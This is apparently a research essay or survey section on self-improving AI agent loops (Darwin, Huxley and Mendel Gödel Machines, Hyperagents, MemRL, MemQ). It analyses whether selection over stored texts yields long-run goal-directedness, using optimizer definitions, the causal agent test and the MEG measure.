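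A larger run on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. Because these problems may have appeared in the models' training data, Wang, Piękos and colleagues also tested their best agent on a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench-Live Lite. Using a different model, the agent solved 27.0% of the problems there, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

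Other systems have since adopted descendant-based selection. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley sampling rule but changes what the editing agent reads. The agent may be given one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, instead of the log of one failure. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, success on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The horizon is the same as in the Huxley system, so the additional gains Liu and colleagues report come from better-informed edits.

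### What the theorem assumes

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) presents the Huxley measure as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. The basis for this is a theorem of Wang, Piękos and colleagues about *clade metaproductivity*, the expected performance of the agent finally chosen from a clade once the search has used up its budget. They show that, in their setting, anyone who knew this quantity exactly could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions.

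The setting is narrow:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and nothing earns reward before the end.
- Tests are repeatable, so the expected result for an agent on a task never depends on when the test happens or on what came before.
- The budget is finite and known. Each modification costs one unit of it, and proofs cost nothing.
- The machine has full knowledge of the utility function.

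In the proof, the machine compares a parent with its new child at each step and keeps one of them. The final agent can come only from the clade (the agent and its descendants) of the one it keeps, so the value of keeping an agent equals the expected performance of the final agent chosen from its clade. A Gödel machine would therefore keep the agent with the higher value.

The theorem does not show that the pooled success rate is close to that quantity. The exact value depends on future results and on the remaining budget. When one modification is left, for example, only the next child matters, so an agent's ability to produce good grandchildren no longer helps. The pooled rate still includes old grandchildren at full weight, and the growing τ only makes the selector follow that rate more closely.

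The first assumption also removes the trade-off between present and future. If nothing earns reward before the end, choosing Q over P uses up one modification but sacrifices nothing else. In Schmidhuber's machine, rewards arrive throughout its life, and even the time spent on proofs counts against it. A company that let its agent serve customers while the agent evolved would also face the trade-off, because every week with a weaker agent would mean worse service. The Huxley experiments did not test whether a selector should accept such a loss, or how large a loss it would accept.

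### When the agent can edit its own method of improvement

The Darwin system has a fixed step in which o1 reads a log and writes the instruction for the next modification. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step editable. A hyperagent is one program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including itself. The meta agent can read the archive and all earlier results, and it receives the number of iterations left.

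A hyperagent cannot alter the tasks, the scoring, the frozen model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, parent selection is also fixed. It closely follows the Darwin formula, but replaces the 0.5 with the average score of the three best agents. In both formulas, working children lower an agent's weight whatever they score, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their rule favours hyperagents that "generate strong descendants". The agents can change how they produce successors, but the selector still ranks each agent by its own present score.

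Some foresight may enter through the meta agent. A model that knows it has 90 iterations left could first improve the tools for making modifications and turn to the tasks later. The stored text also came to contain plans. In runs that covered both reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, the hyperagents wrote a tracker for scores across generations and a memory for conclusions. In one entry, they noted that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63%, but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced, at 61%. They proposed combining the two. In a later entry, they recorded that accuracy had fallen to 52% and set a target of 62–64% for the next version. Writing these entries involved predicting the results of changes, which is more than keeping what has worked. But no entry describes accepting a lower score now for a higher one later.

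Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether selection on present scores had also improved the ability to improve. They took hyperagents from those runs, held their meta agents fixed, and gave them 50 iterations to build a grader for olympiad mathematics. The best graders reached a median score of 0.630 on new tasks, against 0.0 with the original meta agent. Both setups started from 0.0. The original task agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain may come from fixing the format. With 200 iterations and editable meta agents, the advantage mostly disappeared (0.640 against 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant).

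The researchers chose these hyperagents by scoring each agent on the largest gain among its descendants, discounted by the number of generations in between. So the loop had produced agents with good prospects, but identifying them required a score that counted descendants, which the loop's own selector didn't have.

Other work applies the search to the selection process itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which hyperagents modify parent selection. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves its exploration policies by testing them in simulations built from records of earlier discoveries. The coding agent stays the same. A selector that simulates where a branch might lead would come closer to the strong sense than one that adds up old test results.

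### Evolved prompts

The same question applies to prompts, which hyperagents can evolve because prompts are part of the editable code. In the paper-review task, early prompts gave the model a persona, such as a "rigorous" reviewer. Later prompts set out stages, checklists and explicit rules for accepting or rejecting papers. Accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0.0 to a median of 0.710 over five runs. The starting score again reflected answers in the wrong format. The median stayed at 0.0 in runs without the archive and in runs where the original meta agent made every change.

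These runs lasted 100 iterations, but each paper was a separate problem, so the scoring horizon was a single task. A decision on one paper had no effect on the next, so a prompt could not score higher overall by doing worse on one paper to do better on a later one.

The two prompt experiments described earlier had longer horizons. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, a prompt's survival depended on many answers, but no answer made a later problem easier or harder, so looking ahead still had no benefit. In the donation game of Vallinder and Hughes, by contrast, a strategy could give resources away early and recover them through its reputation before selection.

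### What each fitness counts

The table sorts the systems by what enters the score that decides which text survives or reproduces.

| What the fitness counts | Systems | What a present loss could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The present task | Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA, Hyperagents and their review prompts | A better result later in the same task |
| The whole episode | Market prompts | Nothing, because the sums are independent |
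| The whole episode | Strategies in the donation game | Gifts from later partners |
| Descendants | Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines | Better successors |
| All remaining reward | Original Gödel machine, in theory | Any later gain that it can prove |

As with MemRL, a task in the first row can contain many turns, and an agent may use some of them for work whose benefit appears only in the final result.

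In the fourth row, the descendants are later versions of the agent, and the score covers nothing else the agent leaves behind. If Q writes tests for its own code, its children inherit them and Q gets credit. Q gets no credit for equally good tests for the program it is repairing, because the benchmark resets that program, as in the memory experiments.

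## Is keeping what worked the same as pursuing a goal?

Except for the original Gödel machine, the selectors described so far rank texts mainly by past results. A natural objection is that such a filter has no goal, just as a sieve does not have the goal of finding large stones. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what counts as an "optimizer", and AI alignment researchers have defined the word in different ways.

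### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, split optimization into two kinds. A selection process tries many options, gets a score for each, and outputs one. The quality of an option doesn't depend on what the process tried earlier, and only the final output matters. A control process follows a single path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, for which every steering decision counts and affects which decisions remain open. The essay *Control vs Selection* illustrates selection, by contrast, with a device that could take you to any point in space and back until you found the target.

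The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes close to pure selection, since its tests are repeatable and only the final agent counts. A support agent is further from pure selection because each time it uses a note with a real customer, it both tests the note and gives the customer an answer. Demski regards even the multi-armed bandit, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with fixed average payoffs, as a control problem because every choice also brings a real gain or loss.

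The payoff game contains both kinds. A note's average score from a random start doesn't depend on earlier moves, as selection requires. But when a note inherits its own state, earlier moves affect its score.

Demski counts both selection and control as optimization, so the loop qualifies either way. Demski admits that the boundary between the two is informal. Natural selection, for instance, is clearly a form of selection, but it runs continuously in the real world, as a controller does. A deployed loop also has features of both.

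### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Alex Flint proposes a behavioural test in *The ground of optimization*. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting points (its basin of attraction) towards a small set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. Billiard balls fail the test, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

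Applying the test to the payoff game means overwriting most of the cooperating notes in an archive with "always defect". With ten scored turns and a random start, one surviving cooperating note is enough for recovery, since it never scores below −1 and a defecting note never scores above −4. The basin is narrower when selection follows every step. In the five-learner example, four cooperators recovered from one defector, but a lone cooperator among defectors would have disappeared. If no cooperating note survives and nothing writes a new one, cooperation cannot return at any horizon; in Flint's terms, the system has been pushed beyond the edge of its basin and "dies".

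The loop therefore passes the test, within limits, but so does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. A one-turn selector that always returns to "always defect" also passes, so the test alone doesn't show that a loop optimizes for the long run.

Changing the rules is more informative than changing the archive. If defection stopped lowering the next reward, a ten-turn selector would switch to any defecting note in the archive once it had new scores, so its target is reward within the scoring horizon, not cooperation itself. One critic of Flint's definition argued that agency also requires learning, the ability to steer towards an outcome without knowing in advance which environment one is in. The loop can do this too, but only after it has collected new scores.

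Flint applies the definition to the whole system and thinks there is often no answer to which part does the optimizing, just as there is none to whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

### Searching by an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through a space of options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because although people optimized it to keep water in the bottle, it doesn't search for anything. Learning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible weights, and planning algorithms are optimizers too.

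This definition is stricter than Flint's, but a selector with a fitness formula still meets it, because the stored texts are its options and the formula is its objective. A frozen model doesn't become an optimizer by following the note "always cooperate". With the selector switched off, the model and its note resemble the bottle cap, since an earlier search shaped their behaviour but that search has stopped.

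The selector's formula determines what it optimizes. A selector that adds up reward over twenty turns optimizes twenty-turn reward. A one-turn selector whose notes inherit their own states also optimizes, but its objective includes only present reward. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *behavioral objective* for the objective an ideal observer would infer from a system's behavior. Someone watching the one-turn loop cooperate would infer that it values later turns, although no part of it represents them. Two loops can therefore behave identically even though only one has long-run reward as its explicit objective.

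Demski objects that the definition excludes some powerful controllers, such as plants, which achieve complicated results without any explicit target. It would also exclude a loop without a formula, in which people pass on the prompts that have worked well for them. Such a loop might favour long-run results as reliably as one with a formula.

A loop with a scoring formula is therefore an optimizer under each of these definitions. If its scores include later effects and its texts can produce the necessary behaviour, it also optimizes long-run outcomes in the weak sense. None of this requires foresight, but the loop's lack of foresight limits what it can achieve.

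### What a search without foresight costs

Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices and succeeds only if all of them are right. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible plans. Every wrong plan scores zero, so a plan with 19 correct choices scores the same as one with none. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a search that learns only from the scores of the plans it tries needs at least (2²⁰ + 1)/2, or about 524,000, trials on average. Guessing at random, with repeats, takes about twice as many.

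If each correct choice earns its own point, the problem becomes easy. A search can start with any plan, change one choice at a time, and keep each change that raises the score. Twenty comparisons are enough. An ordinary evolutionary search usually needs more trials. According to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), the number of trials for n choices grows at least as fast as n log n for most classic evolutionary algorithms, while the best possible method needs only on the order of n/log n.

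A planner with a correct model of the payoffs needs no real trials, but it may still need a lot of computation, because finding the one good plan could also mean checking hundreds of thousands of possibilities in the model. The planner avoids that work only if the model includes the reasons certain choices have high payoffs.

The difference matters most when results arrive slowly. If each score takes a year to arrive, a selector gets one generation a year, no matter how quickly the model writes new notes. The table assumes that each plan takes a year to score.

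| What earns a score | Trials | One plan at a time | 1,000 plans at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the complete plan | about 524,000 on average | 524,000 years | about 525 years |
| Each choice separately | 21 (a starting plan and 20 changes) | 21 years | 1 year |
| Nothing, because a planner has a correct model | 0 | no wait | no wait |

The amount of information in each result explains the gap. Identifying one plan among 2²⁰ takes 20 bits, where one bit answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A comparison that settles one choice supplies a full bit. The first blind trial of a complete plan supplies about 0.00002 bits on average, because it will almost certainly fail and its failure rules out only one plan. No pass-or-fail result can supply more than one bit, however long the run. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative,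 applies this limit to training on long chains of reasoning and estimates a gain of less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. That estimate concerns changes to weights, but the one-bit limit also applies to a selector that receives a single pass-or-fail result at the end of a long run.

### Partial credit from a model that experiments

A search can sometimes favor partial solutions even when only the complete one is useful. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated organisms with 20 possible neural connections, where only one arrangement was useful. An evolutionary search over fixed arrangements never found it. When genes could leave some connections open, and each organism tried random settings for these during its life, the population found the arrangement after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, makes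 the general point that learning gives value to part of a set of genes that would otherwise be useless without the rest.

A note can leave choices open in the same way. Suppose it correctly fixes some of the 20 choices, and the model gets 1,000 random attempts at the rest within one run. The run succeeds about 39% of the time with 9 choices fixed, 62% with 10, and 86% with 11. Because better partial notes succeed more often, selection can improve the notes step by step.

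Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, dispute that the simulation demonstrated the biological effect it was meant to illustrate, in which behaviour that animals once had to learn becomes genetically fixed. The arithmetic of partial credit doesn't depend on that dispute, but it does require the organism to recognise success when it occurs, as Hinton and Nowlan state in a footnote. A model can check immediately whether a program runs, but not whether a plan will succeed next year, so this kind of partial credit tends to be missing when the scoring horizon is long.

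### Outcomes that end the loop

A selector can't learn from a result that destroys it. Suppose a note improves every day's score but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of wiping out the archive and stopping the system. While the system runs, its records contain the gains and no disaster, so the selector ranks the note above a safer one. The system has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 days with this note.

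Selecting among many separate loops could reveal the danger. If 1,000 companies each ran a loop with the risky note, about 306 loops would end within a year, and someone comparing the companies would notice. This helps only if the disasters are separate and some loops survive them. A planner whose model includes the risk can recognize the danger before any disaster happens.

But selection has an advantage over planning. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* observes that an outer process judges by actual consequences, which is much simpler than modelling the expected consequences of many possible futures. A process that selects texts can therefore keep a useful note even if nobody can explain why it works. A planner is limited by its model and may confidently reject a good plan.

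### Better guesses and predicted values

Real loops rarely search blindly, because a capable model uses its knowledge of programming, customers or games to write new notes. Even moderately good guesses eliminate most of the attempts a blind search would need. Suppose the model writes a fresh plan for each attempt and gets each of the 20 choices right with the same probability, independently of the others.

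| Chance that each choice is right | Chance that the whole plan is right | Average number of plans needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 1,048,576 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 95% | 36% | 3 |

Here, success now depends mostly on the model rather than the selector. But the independence assumption is optimistic, because a model that makes the same mistake in every plan won't succeed by writing more plans.

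The selector can improve too. Demski points out that some search algorithms build a model of how scores vary across the options and use it to choose what to try next. When each trial takes a lot of resources, it can be worth planning the trials to learn as much as possible from them.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy calculation of when selection should favour a learner that does its own searching. They measure optimization in bits, one for each time a search halves the remaining options. Let the outer process have P bits to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Finding a learner that can do x bits of searching on every task costs f(x) bits, and the rest goes into tuning its behaviour. Each task then receives

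$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

With P = 2,000 and no internal search, each of 10 kinds of task gets 200 bits. If it takes 500 bits to find a learner that does 10 bits of searching, the total for each kind falls to 160 bits. With 100 kinds of task, the same learner raises the total for each kind from 20 bits to 25. The totals with and without the learner are equal at 50 kinds.

Hubinger and colleagues were writing about training weights. For a loop around a capable frozen model, f(x) may be much smaller, because the model can already plan and a single sentence in a note may be enough to make it plan. Selection could then favour planning even when the tasks are far less varied, though a present-maximising model would still have no reason to act on a plan that reduces its reward today.

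### Where foresight enters

Loops can be ordered by what they need before they can favour a text.

*Retention after the fact* requires that the text itself has already been used and its result observed. The simulated market kept prompts whose agents had stayed solvent, and population-based training copied learners that had scored well. *Optimisation*, an essay on selective and predictive processes, warns that behaviour produced this way need not involve an intention to reach the outcome and tends to generalise poorly to new conditions.

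*Ranking by a learned value* turns past results into an estimate that guides the next choice. MemQ's memory values and the Huxley system's pooled success rates are examples. Both can favour a text that scores poorly itself because its descendants have done well. But the estimate adjusts to changes only as new results come in. With a learning rate of 0.1, a memory valued at 1 that suddenly begins to fail drops below a rival valued at 0.5 only after seven failures. The starting value that MemQ gives a new memory is a kind of prediction, but it is based on ancestry, not on what the new text would cause.

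*Explicit planning* uses a model of consequences. It can favour a text that has never been tried, or drop one that has always worked, because of predicted results. This is the first step that involves the foresight required by the strong definition of a non-myopic optimizer. The distinction between planning and learned estimates is not perfectly sharp, since every learned estimate relies on some assumption about the future, usually that it will resemble the past.

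The selector has foresight if it works out what each text would lead to and ranks the texts accordingly, as the original Gödel machine would do by proof. The foresight can also come from the model, if it writes a note because it predicts a later benefit or follows a note containing instructions to plan. The selector can then be a simple filter on past scores, and the system still meets the strong sense if it accepts a present loss because of the model's forecast.

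A model can supply that forecast and remain myopic, for example when the present request is to write a note that will score well over twenty turns. A model on a later turn can then follow the note without predicting anything. One frozen model may also both act and judge the stored texts, as in CHIME, where it assigns credit. The foresight then belongs to the selector when the model is ranking texts and to the acting model when it is doing the task, even though both use the same weights.

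We can't tell from a high score which arrangement produced it. Redwood Research similarly argues that several quite different motives in a trained model are compatible with behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards.

Announcing a rule change in advance could separate the cases. In the payoff game, an experimenter could tell both the model and the selector that from turn 50 onwards, defection will no longer lower the next reward. If the selector switches to a defecting note at turn 50, before any new scores arrive, it has used a forecast. If it keeps supplying the same planning note but the model now defects, the forecast came from the model. If neither changes until the new scores arrive, the loop has only been keeping what worked.

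## Which part carries the aim, if parts are swapped or removed?

One way to locate the long-run aim is to change only one part of a loop and see what happens to the behaviour. If the aim is in the model, replacing the model should change the aim, and if it is in the archive, erasing the archive should remove it permanently.

This example reuses the payoff game, with the notes "always cooperate" and "always defect" and a model that follows whichever note it is given. The selector scores each run over ten turns from a random start. It keeps a running estimate of each note's total and supplies the note with the higher estimate, but occasionally tries the other. "Always cooperate" averages −0.5 per run and "always defect" −4.5, so the selector now usually supplies "always cooperate". The table lists the predicted results of six changes to this system.

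| Change | At once | After further selection | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one turn instead of ten | No change, because the old estimates still favour cooperation | Defection | The score sets the direction |
| Install another text-following model | Cooperation continues | Cooperation, perhaps from a note that suits the new model better | The aim does not depend on one particular model |
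| Install a present-maximising model that sees the payoffs | Defection | Defection, because both notes now average −4.5 | The score has no effect unless notes can change the model's moves |
| Erase the archive | The model does whatever it does without a note | Cooperation, if something writes a cooperating note | The archive holds what selection has found, and selection can find it again |
| Freeze the selector's ranking | No change | No change, even if the payoffs change | The loop needs selection to correct its behaviour, not to continue it |
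| Reverse the score, so that the lowest total wins | Defection, because that note already has the lower estimate | Defection, or a note that scores even lower | The score sets the direction |

The first prediction depends on which rewards the selector stored. If it had stored the reward from every turn, it could recompute its estimates for a one-turn horizon and switch notes immediately.

Suppose we replace the model with one that does the opposite of whatever its note says. It defects as soon as it reads "always cooperate", but the scores reverse too, so "always defect" now averages −0.5 and "always cooperate" −4.5. After a few trials, the selector supplies "always defect" and the system cooperates again. The loop has returned to its old behaviour using the opposite text, which is a good reason not to place the aim in the note's wording.

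A milder version of this problem arises in real selectors whenever someone upgrades the model. In MemRL, a memory's value is an estimate of the reward that a particular model earns after reading it. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that this model stays the same. After an upgrade, the stored values change only as new results come in, so for a while the selector ranks memories by how well they suited the old model.

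A system's behaviour alone can reveal little about how its selector chooses. Suppose a one-turn score is reversed, so that the selector picks the note with the lowest average reward in the first turn. "Always cooperate" averages −0.5 in that turn and "always defect" averages 0, so the selector supplies "always cooperate", which is the better of the two notes over ten turns. The system looks far-sighted, although its selector ignores later rewards and favours low ones.

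### Swaps that researchers have tried

Two experiments described earlier resemble rows in the table. In the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, the same frozen model became accurate when the market charged for wrong answers and inaccurate when it charged for length. In the donation game of Vallinder and Hughes, the selector stayed the same, but donations rose with one model and fell with another. Changing either the score or the model can therefore change a loop's outcome. The market result is the stronger evidence about direction, because the two markets differed only in what they charged for.

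Other researchers have kept the stored text and replaced the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the best coding agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose code had evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on other models. Wang, Piękos and colleagues did the same with an agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine that had evolved with GPT-5 mini. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming tasks, and also reported results without the 93 tasks that appear in the benchmark used during evolution. The table gives the results without those 93 tasks.

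| Evolved agent | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, 200 SWE-bench tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Darwin, 200 SWE-bench tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Huxley, 207 new tasks | GPT-5 mini, as in evolution | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| Huxley, 207 new tasks | GPT-5 | – | 48.8% |

The Darwin results are good evidence that evolved code can help a model it did not evolve with. The flaws in SWE-bench make the percentages unreliable as measures of ability, but each comparison between the starting and evolved code used the same tasks and the same model. With the evolved code, o3-mini solved 20 more tasks than with the starting code, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 81 more. The two models had done about equally well with the starting code, so the benefit depended heavily on the model.

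The Huxley results are less informative about swapping models. The evolved agent did better with GPT-5 than with GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 is the stronger model. The main results include no score for the starting agent with GPT-5, so we can't tell from them how much the evolved code contributed.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested agents on a benchmark other than the one they had evolved on. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% of the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent gained little on SWE-bench, solving 24.5%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent that had evolved there. Selection finds both general skills and skills that suit only the tasks the selector scored.

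The code that moved included tools the Darwin agents had gained for viewing files by line and editing them by replacing strings of text. It also included a procedure for making several attempts at a task and using another model to choose the best. This procedure is a small selector that moves with the code, but it compares only attempts at the present task, so its horizon ends with that task. The outer selector does not move, because choosing parents and maintaining the archive are not part of an agent's own code.

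These tests measured competence, not a long-run aim. Each task was separate, so no agent could trade success on one task for success on a later one. Even a note with long-run benefits might carry only a habit when moved. If someone moves the note about writing tests to a project that resets after every task, a text-following model will still spend part of every turn on tests, although they no longer have any later benefit. If the note carried the aim, the model should stop writing tests once they no longer served that aim. It stops only when a selector scores the note in the new setting and drops it.

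### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

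Their simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Three variables describe a single run: the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a *mechanism variable* for the rule behind it. The three rules are the mouse's policy, the chance of slipping, and the usual place of the cheese.

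To apply the test, an experimenter changes one rule for many runs, so that the mouse can learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left and the mouse starts going left, the experimenter draws an arrow from the rule for the cheese to the mouse's policy. This arrow points opposite to the order of events in a run, where the choice comes first and the cheese last.

The diagram for a loop with an archive looks like this:

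```
One run:  note supplied → model's move → rewards → fitness

Rules:    payoff rule  → selector's ranking of notes
          scoring rule → selector's ranking of notes
          model's response to each note: no arrows in
```

Suppose the experimenter changes the payoff rule so that defection no longer lowers the next reward. The frozen model doesn't adapt, because it makes the same moves when given the same note. A fixed archive doesn't adapt either. The archive and selector together do adapt, because the selector supplies "always defect" once it has new scores.

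The archive and selector adapt to a new payoff rule only if the model responds to the notes. Kenton and colleagues require that a decision stop responding to changes in the world once the decision has no effects. If the model ignores every note, all notes earn the same, and a new payoff rule gives the selector no reason to rank them differently. A present-maximising model that sees the payoffs would ignore the notes, so an archive and selector built around it would fail the test.

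A similar check identifies the objective. If fitness no longer depended on the rewards, the selector would stop responding to the payoff rule, so the rewards matter only as a means to fitness. On this account, the loop's objective is its fitness score, even if its designers hoped the score would measure something else.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a thermostat. If the heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by their test. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning also fail the test once training ends, but the training process passes. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. In a loop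 with an archive, that process continues during use, as long as the selector keeps updating its scores.

The causal test can find an influence that does not appear in the scoring formula. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, a design meant to remove any incentive to change those opinions. But if the designers fitted that model to past clicks, its predictions reflect how people react to recommendations. If those reactions changed, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy, so one can interpret the recommender as influencing people in a goal-directed way. Similarly, the one-turn selector whose notes inherit their own states would switch from cooperation to defection if defection stopped harming later turns, so by the causal test it responds to long-run effects.

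### Time scale, context and shared aims

The test concerns policies after learning has settled, and learning may take longer to settle than an experiment lasts. Suppose the selector updates its estimates with a learning rate of 0.3 and tries the lower-ranked note in 5% of runs. After the change in payoffs, "always defect" earns 5 per run and "always cooperate" earns 0. The estimate for the defecting note starts at −4.5, rises to −1.65 after one new trial and reaches about 0.35 after two, which exceeds the estimate for the cooperating note (at most 0). Two trials take 40 runs on average, and a selector that never tried the lower-ranked note would never switch. In an experiment that stopped after 20 runs, the selector would fail to switch about three times in four, and the experimenter might conclude that the loop was not an agent.

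Within a single turn, by contrast, the frozen model may adapt without any selector. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans pass the test easily because an experimenter can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. The experimenter can also describe new payoffs in a language model's context. If the model then changes its move in the way that serves some objective, it is an agent within that turn.

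This suggests a way to test the model's myopia separately from the loop's. The experimenter would change only the *later* consequences described in the context. A present-maximising model should make the same move as before, and so should a text-following model whose note reads "always cooperate". If the move changes to suit the new later payoffs, the model itself gives weight to the future, at least with that text in its context. To rule out the text as the source, the experimenter would have to repeat the test without notes that mention long-run results.

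The procedure can't always separate two parts with the same objective. When a human and a robot share a utility function, for example, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues treat as an error to fix in later work. The same could happen if the model were instructed to maximise reward over twenty turns and the selector also scored results over twenty turns. Both might adapt to a change in the payoffs, and the procedure would then identify one agent where there could be two.

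### Two boundaries around one system

Papers on these systems differ on which parts belong to the agent. Zhang and colleagues define MemRL's behaviour as one joint policy, a sum over memories that combines the selector's choice with the model's response, so the agent includes both the model and the selector.

Liao and colleagues put MemQ's frozen model outside, in the rule by which the environment changes:

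$$P(\mathcal{M}' \mid s, \mathcal{M}, A) = \sum_{\tau} \pi_{\text{LLM}}(\tau \mid s, A)\;\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup \{\text{Build}(s,\tau)\}\big]$$

Here A is the set of memories that the selector retrieves for task s, and τ is the model's attempt. Build turns the attempt into a new memory, which is added to the old archive 𝓜 to make the new archive 𝓜′. The bracket is 1 if the attempt produces 𝓜′ and 0 otherwise. The only policy left to optimise is the choice of A, and the language model is part of the selector's environment.

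The same running system fits both descriptions. Suppose a selector supplies a note about writing tests in 70% of tasks and a note about quick patches in the rest. The model writes tests 90% of the time after reading the first note and 10% of the time after reading the second, so the system writes tests in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of tasks. Replacing the model with one that writes tests only half the time after the first note, but responds to the second as before, lowers the figure to 38%. The same swap changes the agent's policy if the agent's boundary is drawn as in MemRL, but only its environment if the boundary is drawn as in MemQ.

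Kenton and colleagues explain how both can be reasonable. Which variables count as decisions depends on which ones the diagram includes. If it omits a decision, the procedure instead labels the variables directly affected by that decision as decisions. MemRL's sum over memories leaves out the retrieval step, so the decision is the model's action. If the diagram includes retrieval and the model's response is fixed, the decision is retrieval. Similarly, if the diagram omits fitness, the rewards that feed into it are labelled as objectives instead.

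Some boundaries lead to wrong conclusions, as another example from Kenton and colleagues shows. In an actor-critic learner, the critic estimates the reward for each action and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. A detailed diagram contains two agents. The critic's objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high estimate, so neither has the reward itself as its objective. A coarser diagram that leaves out the estimates contains one agent, whose objective is the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams, but they reject one that treats only the critic as an agent, because it would lead to the conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the reward, when in practice it is.

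Similarly, one step in MemRL moves each memory's value towards the rewards observed, and another ranks memories by those values. Someone who examined the steps separately might find only an estimator and a ranking rule, and conclude that nothing in MemRL aims at reward. A safety analysis therefore needs a description of the whole system, even if the description of each step is also correct.

### Measuring goal-directedness

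The causal test only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

To calculate it, one first chooses the decisions and the utility function. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, one then finds the most random policy that reaches it. The resulting set covers every degree of competence, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. For a single decision d with n options, made in situation s by a system with policy π, the measure is

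$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi'(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where π′ ranges over that set. A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The payoff game is small enough for the same calculation. Suppose that, for one move in the middle of a run, utility is the reward of this turn plus the next, so that cooperating is worth 1/2 more than defecting. If an experimenter gives a text-following model one of the two notes at random, the model cooperates half the time and scores 0. If a selector supplies "always cooperate" 90% of the time, the same model scores 0.37, though only the mix of notes has changed.

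The result is also 0.37 if we treat the selector's choice of note as the decision and the model as part of the environment, as in MemQ. Treating both the choice of note and the model's move as decisions still gives 0.37, because the note affects the reward only through the move. MEG can therefore show that selection has made the system's behaviour fit a long-run goal, but in this example it can't show which part the goal belongs to.

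The measure also scores consistently avoiding a goal the same way as pursuing it. A system that always cooperates makes the best choice for the two-turn reward and the worst one for the present reward, but scores 0.69 for both. MacDermott and colleagues mention a possible correction that makes the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random choice. With this correction, the system's score for the present reward becomes −0.69, while its score for the two-turn reward stays the same.

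Even the corrected score doesn't measure how much the future counts. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves MEG unchanged, so in this two-option game every discount factor above 1/2 gives constant cooperation the same score. Distinguishing a discount factor of 0.6 from one of 0.9 would require a game with several options whose benefits arrive after different delays.

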